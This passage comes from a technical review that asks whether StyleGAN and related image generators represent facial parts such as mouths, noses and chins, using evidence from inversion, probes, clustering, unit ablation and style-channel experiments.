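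A generator trained on portraits is unlikely to have a variable for cars, yet a code in W+ can make it draw a car. Finding a W+ code that reproduces someone's portrait is therefore poor evidence that the generator had learned that person's eyes or mouth, because much of the information may have come from the search for the code.

Interpolating between the latent codes of human faces worked well, but interpolating between those of other images failed, and the contours of human faces sometimes appeared in the intermediate images. Abdal and colleagues suspected that the early layers still produced a face-like structure, which the later layers then covered. They concluded that only the codes for human faces were meaningful.

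The researchers also used those codes to transfer expressions from one person to another. They subtracted the code of a person's neutral face from that of the same person with an expression such as a smile, then added the difference to someone else's code. Adding the pixel-by-pixel difference between the first person's two photographs to the second person's photograph would have put the smile where the first person's mouth was.

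Another result is harder to interpret as evidence for separate parts. When the researchers removed the nose from a portrait, the reconstruction also had no nose, and its eyes and mouth were largely unaffected. However, the search was set up to match the altered portrait, including the gap, and W+ is flexible enough to allow that match.

To avoid that freedom, Karras and colleagues searched W instead in their 2019 paper. They could reconstruct StyleGAN2's own images almost perfectly, but their reconstructions of real photographs from the training set clearly differed from the originals. This counts against the idea that the generator retrieves training photographs, as did the inversion tests on Progressive GAN.

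## Reading facial parts out of the generator's activations

Moving a latent code shows how a face changes, but not which values inside the generator correspond to the mouth. To find out, researchers train probes on the activations. A complex enough probe could find the mouth in any generator's activations, so the informative tests use simple probes or few labelled examples. It also matters whether probes find mouths more easily than areas of the face that have no name.

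### Learning from one labelled face

Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021), in *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*, tested whether a single labelled face is enough. Their method for StyleGAN2 has five steps:

1. Use inversion to find a latent code that reproduces a photograph of a face.
2. Run the generator on that code and record the activations at every grid size from 4×4 to 512×512.
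3. Enlarge all the feature maps to 512×512 and stack them, so that each pixel has its own list of several thousand numbers, one from each map.
4. Train a small segmenter, a network that assigns each pixel to a part, on the lists and hand-drawn labels for one face.
5. Apply the segmenter to the lists for other faces.

If a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations of successive layers, U enlarges feature maps and ⊕ stacks them, the lists are

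F = U(a₁) ⊕ U(a₂) ⊕ … ⊕ U(aₙ)

The photographs and labels came from CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits. The generator had trained on FFHQ, without labels for facial parts.

The usual score for this task is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the predicted mouth and the labelled mouth each cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the IoU is 80/120, or 67 on a scale from 0 to 100.

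With ten classes, the best segmenter, a small convolutional network that can take neighbouring pixels into account, scored 77.9 after training on one labelled face and 85.2 after training on ten. A linear classifier, which can only take weighted sums of a single pixel's activations, still scored 74.0 after training on one. Such a simple classifier can't learn much about faces from one example, so most of the useful information must already have been in the activations.

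An ordinary segmentation network, trained on labelled photographs without the generator's activations, needed about 150 labelled faces to match the result obtained from the activations with one label, and about 500 to match the result with ten.

These overall scores weight each class by its area, so skin, hair and background dominate them. With ten labels, the mouth scored 84.6, the nose 82.9 and the eyes 74.0, but the ears only 27.0 and clothes 23.6. The unweighted average of the ten classes is about 68, well below the weighted 85.2. Tritrong and colleagues suggest that clothes scored low because they vary so much. Ears may have a similar problem, since hair often covers them.

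The choice of layers also affected the score. With one label, the activations from the 16×16 and 32×32 grids scored 79.1 on their own, slightly more than all the layers together. The coarser grids scored 59.6 and the finer ones 69.0. The 16×16 and 32×32 layers also controlled the smaller facial features in the style-mixing experiments.

### Shapes that aren't parts

In a supplement, Tritrong and colleagues tested whether their method works only for real parts. They drew random, meaningless shapes without clear edges on a face and trained the segmenter on those. The segmenter found the same regions on other people's faces and in other poses, even when a turn of the head stretched a region or hid part of it.

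This is useful for labeling images, but it weakens the case that the generator represents parts. If a segmenter can learn to mark an arbitrary blob from one example, then learning to mark a nose from one example doesn't show that the generator has a variable for noses.

A simpler explanation fits both results. The activations at a pixel may encode its position on the face, such as "just below the left corner of the mouth". A segmenter could then learn any region from one example. Vetter and Troje's blending program used similar position information without having a mouth variable.

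Even so, learning such addresses without labels is a considerable achievement, and it counts against pixel blending. When two badly aligned portraits are averaged, the same pixel can be part of one person's lip and another person's chin, so it has no single address. The addresses also can't just be rows and columns of the image, because the shapes follow the head as it turns.

Real parts may still be easier to find than random shapes. Tritrong and colleagues published example images for this test but no IoU scores. A stricter test would compare each part with random shapes of the same size. It would also need to control for visible edges, which make a mouth easier to outline than a patch of cheek, regardless of what the generator has learned.

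### A direction for each part

Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested how far weighted sums can go when there are plenty of labels. Their read-out is

S = U(T₁·a₁) + U(T₂·a₂) + … + U(Tₙ·aₙ)

Each T is a table of weights, with a row for each class and a column for each feature map in that layer. S contains a score for each class at every pixel, and the class with the highest score becomes the pixel's label.

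Enlarging a feature map only takes weighted averages of its values, so the result is the same whether the program enlarges the maps before or after applying T. The read-out therefore amounts to multiplying each pixel's list of activations by one large table, which for StyleGAN2's faces has 15 rows and 5,568 columns. Each row defines a direction in the space of activations, and a pixel counts as nose if its activations score higher in the nose direction than in any of the other 14.

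Hand-labelling tens of thousands of generated faces would have been too expensive, so Xu and Zheng used a segmentation network trained on CelebAMask-HQ to label 51,200 StyleGAN2 faces for training and another 10,000 for testing. Their scores therefore measure agreement with that network, not with human annotators.

The linear read-out reached a mean IoU of 79.7, counting all classes equally, and the better of two nonlinear read-outs reached 81.0. The nose scored 94.7, the eyes 91.0, the lower lip 91.2 and the upper lip 87.8. Ears scored 80.5 and clothes 72.5, which suggests that the activations contain enough information about both, but ten labelled faces are too few to extract it. Only earrings (22.8) and hats (11.1) did badly. The mean fell to 70.2 with sixteen labelled faces and to 55.6 with one.

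Xu and Zheng conclude that GANs encode the parts of an image linearly. Their results show that a linear read-out can separate the classes, but the later layers might not use the directions it found. With 5,568 numbers to draw on, a linear read-out could also separate many other regions, including ones as arbitrary as Tritrong and colleagues' random shapes.

Xu and Zheng also used the read-out for editing. A user redraws the outline of the hair, for example, and a search adjusts the latent code until the read-out matches the new drawing. This doesn't show that the directions control the parts, because the search changes the latent code, not the activations along those directions. They also ran the same kind of search with a segmentation network that only receives the finished image.

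### Thirty-four parts from sixteen faces

*DatasetGAN* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2021) used much finer labels. One annotator outlined and labelled 34 classes of parts on 16 generated faces, taking about 19 minutes per face. Ten small networks then learned to classify a pixel from its 5,056 activations in StyleGAN, and a vote across their outputs decided the class.

To produce training data with little manual labelling, Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 faces with automatic labels, discarded the 10% on which the ten networks' predictions differed most, and trained an ordinary segmentation network on the rest. They tested that network on real photographs. With 34 classes, its mean IoU was 53.5, compared with 45.8 for a network trained first on labelled everyday photographs and then on the 16 faces. With eight broad classes, the scores were 70.0 and 62.8.

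Most of the mistakes involved thin structures, such as wrinkles, or parts with no visible boundary, such as a cat's neck. The mistakes on thin structures may only reflect the difficulty of outlining anything a few pixels wide. Those on parts with no visible boundary are more relevant to whether the generator has learned parts, because a system with its own division of the face might not need a boundary it can see.

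These experiments show that StyleGAN's activations are useful for finding parts, but other networks do about as well. Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, compared DatasetGAN with several alternatives, each trained without labels on the same kind of images. SwAV is a recognition network that doesn't generate images at all. MAE learns to fill in missing patches. The table gives the mean IoU on real photographs, with the number of classes in brackets:

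| Source of the activations | Faces (34) | Cats (15) | Horses (21) | Bedrooms (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, using DatasetGAN's method | 57.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 31.3 |
| Diffusion model, using the same method | 56.0 | 47.6 | 60.8 | 47.9 |
| SwAV | 56.9 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 42.4 |
| MAE | 58.8 | 52.4 | 63.4 | 45.0 |

SwAV's activations worked as well as the GAN's for finding 34 facial parts, even though SwAV doesn't generate faces. Being able to find these parts easily in a network's activations is therefore not a sign that the network builds faces from parts.

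The GAN kept up with the alternatives only on faces, the one category with aligned photographs. Alignment may have helped it, but the difference could also arise because GANs generate better faces than horses or bedrooms.

Recent work has moved further from GANs. *One-shot In-context Part Segmentation* (2025) combines activations from Stable Diffusion and DINOv2, a general-purpose recognition network, to segment a face into ten classes from one labelled example. The paper uses Tritrong and colleagues' method as a baseline.

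### Clusters without labels

With a labelled probe, researchers test only for what they have labelled. Clustering is more informative here because a program sorts the activations by similarity before anyone names the groups.

Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, clustered the generator's activations with spherical k-means. The method chooses K directions in activation space, assigns each grid position to the closest one, and moves each direction to the average of its group, then repeats the last two steps. On a 32×32 layer of the original StyleGAN, some clusters covered the eyes, nose and mouth on different faces.

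The researchers chose the layer and the value of K by looking at the results, so they selected for clusters that looked like parts. They then averaged each feature map's squared activations within a cluster to measure how much the map contributes to it, and used these measurements to transfer parts between faces.

*Perceptually Validated Precise Local Editing for Facial Action Units with StyleGAN* (2021) linked clusters of this kind to action units, the small muscle movements that make up facial expressions. It assigned each action unit a list of clusters, so the movements and clusters didn't have to match one to one.

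Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, found that facial parts in StyleGAN2 are poorly suited to k-means, which works best when each group is a compact clump around its average. They calculated the average activations for each of the 15 labelled classes and assigned every pixel to the nearest average. This gave a mean IoU of only 49.6, compared with 82.7 for a trained linear classifier. The parts are therefore easy to separate with flat boundaries but don't form compact clumps.

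Their own method, KLiSH, looks for groups that flat boundaries can separate:

1. Use k-means to divide the activations into many small clusters.
2. Train a linear classifier for each cluster to tell it apart from all the others.
3. Find the cluster whose classifier does worst, and merge it with the one it resembles most.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until the desired number of clusters remains.

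With 26 clusters, KLiSH reached a mean IoU of 56.3 on StyleGAN2's faces, compared with 52.6 for k-means. It found separate clusters for the eyes, nose, upper lip and lower lip. These scores are the best of five runs, and the researchers chose the number of clusters themselves. Before scoring, a program matched the clusters to the 15 labelled classes and combined several into one class where that raised the score.

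KLiSH forms its clusters without part labels, so they are better evidence that the generator has learned facial parts than a labelled probe is, but some clusters are more informative than others. Lips and eyes differ from the surrounding skin in colour and texture, so a generator that had only learned textures might also produce clusters for them. A nose has the same colour as the cheeks, which is apparently why the activations of a network trained to colour black-and-white portraits were poor at locating it in Tritrong and colleagues' experiments. A nose cluster therefore needs some other explanation, such as shading, position on the face or a variable for noses.

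KLiSH also assumes that the clusters easiest to separate are the most meaningful. Its success varied between generators. With 26 clusters, it scored only 29.0 on Progressive GAN, lower than on StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2 had a better design and different training photographs, and either could explain the gap.

### Dividing feature maps into places and appearances

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PANDA*, separated where something is from what it looks like. Arrange the activations of one layer for face i as a table Z(i), with a row for each feature map and a column for each position on the grid. Their method, PandA, approximates it as

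Z(i) ≈ A · Λ(i) · Pᵀ

Each column of P is a "part", a pattern of positions on the grid. Each column of A is an "appearance", a combination of feature maps. The table Λ(i) records how strongly each appearance is present in each part of face i. The program chooses A and P to minimise the squared error over many faces,

sum over i of ‖Z(i) − A(AᵀZ(i)P)Pᵀ‖²

and allows no negative numbers in P.

This is the same ban that led non-negative factorization to learn noses and mouths. Oldfield and colleagues adopted it because they wanted separate, localised parts. Their method therefore favours such parts over patterns that cover the whole face, which makes finding them weaker evidence about StyleGAN.

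P is also the same for every face, so a PandA part is a fixed area of the grid. An "eyes" part covers the area where eyes usually are, even on a face whose eyes are elsewhere. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes aligned images, and they added an optional step that adjusts the parts to each image.

The appearances don't have this limitation, because they are combinations of feature maps and can occur anywhere on the grid. The researchers frequently found an appearance for the background in all five kinds of generator they tested, including three versions of StyleGAN. They also found appearances for skin and sky. These resemble materials more than facial parts, which fits the idea that generators learn textures.

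PandA's edits are also more local than edits using StyleGAN2's style channels. When PandA changed the nose on 10,000 faces, the change outside the nose was 1.17 times the change inside it, compared with 1.70 for the style channels. But PandA adds the new appearance directly to the chosen positions on the grid, while a style channel scales an entire feature map. Much of the difference therefore comes from the editing method, so it doesn't show that PandA found better part variables.

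### Baselines for a probe

A probe could score highly for several reasons even if the generator doesn't represent facial parts. For example, the probe itself might learn to recognise parts from its labelled examples. The linear results largely rule this out for the larger parts, because a weighted sum of one pixel's activations can't compute much. The objection applies more to convolutional segmenters and methods that use thousands of labelled faces.

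A more serious problem is that, on aligned portraits, a probe given only each pixel's coordinates could do well on large areas and fairly well on small ones. Suppose a program ignored the activations and copied the labels from one face onto every other face, pixel for pixel. If the skin area were 600 rows tall and the next face sat 20 rows lower, the IoU for skin would still be 580/620, or 94%. For a mouth 60 rows tall, it would be 40/80, or 50%.

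An untrained generator would be another useful baseline. StyleGAN2's constant grid has different values at each position even before training, so the generator's activations would reveal where each pixel is. They would also depend on w, from which a complex probe might predict the pose. An untrained generator doesn't draw faces, so researchers would have to take the labels from the face the trained generator produces for the same w. If a linear probe did much worse on the untrained activations, the difference would show what training had added.

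Neither Tritrong and colleagues nor Xu and Zheng ran these two baselines, and Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared their methods only with other ways of segmenting or clustering. The nearest substitute is Tritrong and colleagues' comparison with networks trained for other tasks:

| Task the network learned | Score with 1 label | Score with 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Generating faces (StyleGAN2) | 77.9 | 85.2 |
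| Detecting edges | 48.9 | 70.3 |
| Colouring portraits | 49.1 | 66.1 |
| Compressing and rebuilding portraits | 51.6 | 65.5 |
| Solving jigsaws made from portraits | 41.6 | 60.4 |
| Smoothing images while keeping edges | 29.2 | 54.5 |

Smoothing an image requires hardly any knowledge of faces, yet the smoothing network's activations scored 54.5 with ten labels. With one label, they scored only 29.2. The one-label test is therefore the better measure of what a network has learned, and StyleGAN2's lead is larger on that test. But the networks also differed in design, so training may not account for the whole lead.

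Some results can't come from position alone. Glasses appear in about the same place on some faces and not on others, so a probe using only coordinates would have to predict them on every face or none. Xu and Zheng's linear read-out scored 69.9 for glasses and 91 for beds in StyleGAN2's bedrooms, where the camera can be almost anywhere. When Tritrong and colleagues labelled one generated car, seen from one angle, their segmenter found the wheels and windows on cars seen from other angles, though it sometimes failed when the car was unusually large or small.

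StyleGAN2's activations must therefore contain information about the image's content as well as each pixel's position. How much position adds to the scores for eyes and noses is still unknown. Repeating the one-label test on NVIDIA's unaligned face model would be a good way to find out.

### Looking for a chin

The chin is a useful test of whether StyleGAN has learned parts, because neither colour nor a clear edge separates it from the rest of the face. It is the part these studies have tested least.

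*GANORCON* (2021) lists the 19 classes in CelebAMask-HQ, which include the eyes, eyebrows, ears, nose, lips, inside of the mouth, hair, neck, earrings and necklaces. The chin has no class of its own and is labeled as skin, along with the cheeks and forehead. Tritrong and colleagues, Xu and Zheng, and *One-shot In-context Part Segmentation* all used versions of these labels, so their scores can't show whether a probe would find a chin.

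The same labels limit what the clustering results can show. If KLiSH had found a cluster for the chin, the scoring program would probably have combined it with the other skin clusters. It would probably have done the same with a cluster that covered the chin and half of one cheek.

Baranchuk and colleagues used a finer set of 34 classes for faces, which does include the chin and jaw. However, DatasetGAN's score of 57.0 is an average over all 34, and the paper gives the scores for individual parts only in a chart. The test also used just 20 photographs. People can disagree about where the upper edge of a chin is, so a low score for the chin could mean that the annotator drew it inconsistently.

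A segmenter could probably learn to find the chin from one labelled face, since it learned to find random shapes with no clear edges. For the same reason, its success wouldn't show that StyleGAN has a variable for chins. Better evidence would be a small set of internal values that reshape the chin on many faces without changing the mouth.

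## Switching units and style channels on and off

A probe can locate the mouth from a unit that has no effect on how the generator draws it. Suppose two units, p and q, both have high values over the mouth on every face, but the later layers use only p to draw the mouth. Comparing feature maps with faces would give both units the same score. Setting each unit to zero in turn would show which one affects the mouth, because the mouth would fade only when p was off.

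Switching off one unit at a time can also mislead. If two units both helped to produce a mouth, but the later layers used only the larger of their values, the mouth would still appear with either unit off and disappear only when both were off. Researchers therefore have to search for the right set of units before they can test its effect.

### Matching units to objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues looked for units that matched objects, then forced those units on and off. They used Progressive GANs that generated images of rooms and churches, not faces. To locate the objects in each generated image, they used a segmentation network that recognised 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials.

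For each unit, their program enlarges the feature map to image size and marks every position where the value exceeds a threshold. It then calculates the IoU between the marked areas and an object's areas over many images. The program sets a separate threshold for each unit and object, using other images, to make the marks as informative as possible about the object's location.

One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In that unit's layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas.

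When the researchers compared generators, they counted a unit as matching an object if the IoU was above 0.05, which is a low bar for overlap. If a unit's marks and a sofa each covered 100 pixels and shared only ten, the IoU would be 10/190, or 0.053. To check the labels, the researchers showed people the images that activated each unit most strongly. For 201 of the 512 units in one living-room layer, at least half of the answers used the same word. The program had a confident label for 154 of these units, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of them. In one of the five failures, people called a unit "sofa" after looking at its top 20 images, but across 1,000 images it mostly marked ceilings.

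Units in different layers matched different things. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, while those from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. A conference-room generator had separate units for a person's head and body, the closest these models came to facial parts.

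### Removing people but not chairs

To switch off a set of units U, the program sets their values to zero. To switch them on, it sets each unit to its average value at places where the object is present. It then runs the remaining layers and looks for the object in the new image. If s is the share of the tested positions where the object appears, the average causal effect of U on object c is

ACE(U → c) = average of s with U on − average of s with U off

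The researchers divided the result by the object's normal share of the image so they could compare rare objects with common ones. Suppose lamps normally cover 4% of a room image, and cover 10% of the tested positions with the units on and 1% with them off. The effect is (0.10 − 0.01)/0.04, or 2.25.

There are about 4×10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test. The program instead gives each unit a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to force it. It adjusts all 512 numbers together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty for large values, and keeps the 20 units with the highest numbers.

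Switching off 20 units removed most of the people from 1,000 generated images of conference rooms. Switching off other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Switching off the sets for tables and chairs made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely removed it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) write in *On the Units of GANs* that "not every object has a simple causal encoding".

Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms. The researchers suspect that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training photograph contains it. Another possible explanation is that the generator has redundant units for the same object. If the conference-room generator had as many table units as the dining-room one, switching off 20 would leave some of them active.

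Under either explanation, noses and mouths in a face generator would probably be hard to erase, like chairs, because almost every portrait has them. If switching off 20 units failed to erase a nose, that would therefore be weak evidence that the generator has no variables for noses.

Bau and colleagues identified 20 units associated with visible flaws. For images that strongly activated those units, switching them off improved FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units instead left FID almost unchanged at 43.17, so losing 20 units did not by itself make the images worse.

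### Doors on buildings but not in the sky

The researchers switched on 20 door units in the fourth layer of a church generator by setting them to the same fixed values at a single position on the grid. A door usually appeared if the position was a plausible place for one on a building, especially if there was already a window there. The door's size, angle, material and style matched the building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

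Those units seem to indicate that there should be a door, while later layers determine what it looks like and whether it appears at all. If the units had triggered a stored picture of a door, the same door should have appeared everywhere, including in the sky. When the researchers traced the change through the network, it grew until the twelfth layer and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress a door in the sky.

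A more flexible form of patch compositing could produce the same result. A generator that used only patches that fit their surroundings would add different doors to different churches and none to the sky. So the experiment is strong evidence that the generator has variables for doors, but weaker evidence about where a door's pixels come from.

The door units meet three of the stricter requirements for a representation: they are localised, affect the image and work in new positions. This doesn't show that a face generator has similar units for eyes and chins. Objects in scenes vary in position and are often missing, so a scene generator needs a way to determine whether to draw a door and where. A generator trained on aligned portraits never has to omit a chin or put it in a new position.

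### Style channels that act on one region

Wu and colleagues ran interventions on faces, using the style channels of a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. They looked for channels that consistently affect one region of the face:

1. Generate a face and calculate how much each place in the image changes when a style channel increases slightly. The result is a gradient map, here a grid of 32×32 cells.
2. Label each cell as mouth, nose, hair and so on, using a segmentation network.
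3. For each region, mark the cells where the channel has the strongest effect, choosing as many cells as the region contains.
4. Calculate the overlap coefficient, which is the number of marked cells inside the region divided by the square of the region's size.
5. Record which region has the highest coefficient.
6. Repeat for 1,000 faces. The channel counts as locally active if the same region comes first on most faces and the runner-up comes first no more than half as often.

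Suppose the mouth covers 20 cells and the hair 200, and the marks match three quarters of each. The mouth's coefficient is 15/20², or 0.0375, and the hair's is 150/200², or 0.00375, so the channel counts towards the mouth. Dividing by the squared size also gives every region the same average coefficient by chance. If the marks fell at random on the 1,024 cells, a region of m cells would contain m²/1,024 of them on average, giving a coefficient of 1/1,024. Dividing by m alone would favour large regions such as hair and background.

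A gradient measures the effect of a tiny intervention, so this test is causal from the start. Of the 6,048 channels that scale feature maps, 1,871 (30.9%) were locally active. Most of these were in the middle layers. They acted most often on clothes (34.9%) or hair (21%), which leaves about 825 for all other regions. None of the 3,040 tRGB channels had a local effect. They changed colours over larger areas but did not change shapes.

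About 69% of the feature-map channels failed the test, which rules out the idea that StyleGAN2 consists mainly of separate controls for separate parts. The result doesn't by itself count against part representations, because some failures are expected in a generator that also has to vary pose, age and lighting.

A channel can also pass the test while affecting more than one part of the face, because the third step marks a fixed number of cells and ignores how strong the effect is elsewhere. A channel that changed the mouth strongly and the cheeks half as strongly could still count as a mouth channel.

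A smaller share of channels were local in other generators on the same test, 15.3% for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms. The alignment of the face photos may explain part of the gap, since a channel tied to one spot on the grid would change the same facial part in each image but not the same piece of furniture. However, the generators also differed in resolution, and the researchers used a different segmentation network for faces.

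### What the local channels change

Wu and colleagues then changed the most localised channels by larger amounts and judged whether each one did something meaningful:

| Region | Meaningful among the top 10 | Meaningful among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 10 | 19 |
| Background | 10 | 15 |
| Hair | 9 | 17 |
| Nose | 7 | 13 |
| Mouth | 7 | 11 |
| Clothes | 6 | 9 |
| Eye | 5 | 6 |
| Neck | 4 | 7 |
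| Ear | 4 | 6 |

They considered 62 of the top 90 channels meaningful (69%), and 103 of the top 180 (57%). The share fell as the channels became less localised, which suggests that the overlap coefficient helps identify meaningful channels.

But the researchers acknowledge that the counts are subjective, and that some channels do similar things, such as changing the size of the lips. They judged the edits themselves. The counts would be more convincing if they had mixed in randomly chosen channels and had the edits judged by people who didn't know which were which.

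An edit often changes less than a whole facial part. Four channels act on the ear, and they separately control whether it is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring. StyleGAN2 can change the earring while keeping the ear, so it cannot just be working like a photofit kit, which chooses among complete ears copied from photographs.

However, a channel that changes only one part of the face does not necessarily represent that part. A channel could brighten any dark curved lines in the middle of the lower face, and this would mainly change the lips. Clothes and hair have a lot of texture, so the large numbers of channels for them are also consistent with a generator that has mostly learned textures. As with KLiSH's clusters, the nose channels are better evidence that the generator has learned parts.

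### Searching for one channel per attribute

Wu and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with an attribute and looking for a channel that controls it. They collected 1,000 generated faces with, for example, grey hair. For each channel, they calculated how many standard deviations each face was from the average of all generated faces, then took the mean μ and spread σ of those differences. The channel's relevance is

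θ = |μ| / σ

A channel that averages two standard deviations above normal on grey-haired faces scores 4 if its spread across those faces is 0.5. If the spread is 4, it scores only 0.5 because its values vary too much.

This score is a correlation, so the researchers tested the top 30 channels for each attribute by changing them and looking at the images. They began with the 40 attributes in the CelebA labels and dropped 14 that were rare, subjective or too common. For 16 of the remaining 26, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute without obviously changing others. The top-ranked channel did this for 14 of the 16.

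Smiling has a control on the 16×16 grid, while lipstick has one on the 128×128 grid. This fits the style-mixing results, in which expressions depended on coarser layers than colours did. Hairstyles have several controls, including eight for bangs, each of which produces a different style.

The list also includes a single channel on the 32×32 grid that adds or removes a double chin. The best evidence of a chin variable would be a control for chin shape, but this channel controls a fold of flesh below the chin, and the researchers list neck size and wrinkles as related attributes.

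The ten attributes for which the search found no single-channel control include "big nose", "big lips" and "high cheekbones", which describe the shapes of parts. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to correlations in FFHQ between big lips and skin colour, and between high cheekbones and smiling. The search also missed controls for two eyebrow attributes that the overlap method had found, so a failed search doesn't show that no control exists.

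### Disentanglement scores

Wu and colleagues compared whole latent spaces using three scores that run from 0 to 1. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with attribute classifiers, and kept only the clearest positive and negative examples of 31 attributes. They then trained programs to predict the attributes from each face's latent code.

- Disentanglement is high if each number in the code helps to predict only one attribute.
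- Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one number.
- Informativeness measures how accurately the programs predict the attributes.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and S are almost equally informative because StyleGAN2 computes every style channel from w with a weighted sum. They differ in how they divide the information among individual numbers. Changing one number in W alters many style channels at once, and usually several attributes. In a separate test on less natural faces, Wu and colleagues measured disentanglement at 0.54 for W+ and 0.63 for S.

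W's disentanglement score depends partly on its coordinates. Rotating W and adjusting the weighted sums that follow it to compensate would change the score without changing any face. The same can't be done to S, because each style channel scales its own feature map. S's higher score is therefore more informative about how the generator organises faces.

A high score doesn't imply that the generator has learned facial parts. The attributes include gender and hair colour, so a generator with one number for each could score well without any variable for a mouth or nose. The scores also depend on classifiers that learn the correlations in their training photographs. For example, the researchers noticed that their lipstick classifier might fail to detect lipstick on a man.

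The methods ranked in the same order when tested by intervention. When Wu and colleagues changed gender, grey hair and lipstick by equal amounts with each method, adjusting single style channels had fewer side effects on other attributes than using the directions found by InterFaceGAN or GANSpace.

### How many channels share a mouth

Later work found more channels and more sharing between them. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (Yan, Zhao and Shen, 2023) measured how strongly each of the 9,088 style channels affects the mouth. The top 200, about 2%, accounted for 40.6% of the combined strength. The mouth's appearance is concentrated in a small share of the channels, but 200 is a lot for a single part, and the remaining channels together had a larger effect.

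Their measurement probably understates changes in shape. It averages the effect over all the mouth's pixels, so when the edge of a lip moves, pixels that become lighter can cancel out pixels that become darker. It also leaves out the rest of the face, and Yan and colleagues warn that a channel found this way may affect other regions.

A mouth can vary in width, openness, fullness and colour, so one number is unlikely to control them all. Yan and colleagues found that channels in one layer mostly change the mouth's shape, while channels in two later layers mostly change its colour. It is harder to tell whether anything in the generator groups these channels as belonging to a mouth, because the researchers used an external segmentation network to group them.

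Whether one channel is enough depends on the attribute. Both teams found the same channel for lipstick. For eyeglasses, Yan and colleagues list three channels that each control part of the attribute. The teams' search methods also gave very different results for glasses:

| Channel for eyeglasses found by | Change in the glasses score | Average change in other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.40 | 0.76 |
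| Yan and colleagues' method | 2.61 | 0.35 |

The test used only about 20 to 50 faces per attribute, and Yan and colleagues ran it themselves. Still, it shows that a channel judged by eye to control only one attribute can change others more than its target.

Changing several channels together brings back some of the entanglement. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) examined an editor that adjusts W+ codes in response to text. Asked to add bangs to a man, the editor also made large changes in the layers associated with gender, facial structure and makeup, and he no longer looked like the same person. The paper attributes this to training data in which bangs mostly appear on women. Wu and colleagues could change bangs through individual channels, so StyleGAN2 evidently allows more separate control than an editor uses when nothing prevents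 it from following correlations in the data.

### Mouths and eyes on macaques

Testing a StyleGAN2 trained on other faces can help show whether single-channel controls are peculiar to one network trained on FFHQ. In *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025) trained a StyleGAN2 on Japanese and rhesus macaques, then adapted Wu and colleagues' relevance score to look for channels that respond to a movement rather than to a particular expression.

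For mouth opening, the researchers compared expressions such as screaming, barking and yawning with expressions in which the mouth stays closed. For each channel, they subtracted its average relevance to closed-mouth expressions from its average relevance to open-mouth ones. They did the same for closing the eyes, then selected the five channels with the largest differences for each movement.

The average value of the five mouth channels separated open mouths from closed ones across 20 individuals, and the average of the five eye channels did the same for eyes. Changing these channels produced the intended movements. The researchers also found single channels for opening the mouth, reshaping the top of the head, turning the eyes and changing their size.

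The training data made this separation easier. Because few photographs showed macaques with strong expressions, Igaue and colleagues used a motion-transfer program to apply the same 130 frames of movement to photographs of 353 faces. These 45,890 synthetic images made up about 86% of the training set. The training set therefore contained the same movements on many individuals, which is close to ideal for learning to separate expression from identity. FFHQ does not repeat a fixed set of movements across individuals in this way.

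The researchers adjusted the strength of each channel by hand, and some edits exaggerate the monkeys' features beyond what is biologically possible. The mouth-opening channels were mostly in coarse layers, perhaps because opening a macaque's mouth wide changes the shape of the whole lower face. Several of the eye channels were in middle layers.

### Sparse autoencoders on image generators

Units and style channels may not be the best variables to test. A generator could represent the chin as a pattern across many units, each of which also contributes to other things. Researchers now often look for such patterns with sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a long list of activations using a few active features from a large collection. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the standard form. If x is the list of activations, h the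 features and x′ the reconstruction, then

h = T(A·x + a) and x′ = B·h + b

The step T keeps the largest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the tables A and B and the constants a and b to minimise ‖x − x′‖². Each column of B is then a direction in activation space that researchers can strengthen or remove, much as Bau and colleagues did with units.

Most of this work is on diffusion models. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) tracked such features through the denoising steps and used them to predict a picture's layout and to edit the picture. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced how features in one layer influence features in later ones. It found groups of features that affect object placement, style and composition, and changing a whole group could produce effects that changing one feature could not. Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability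 of Diffusion Models*, switched off components of a small face generator but classified them by whether they handled edges, textures or meaning, not by facial part.

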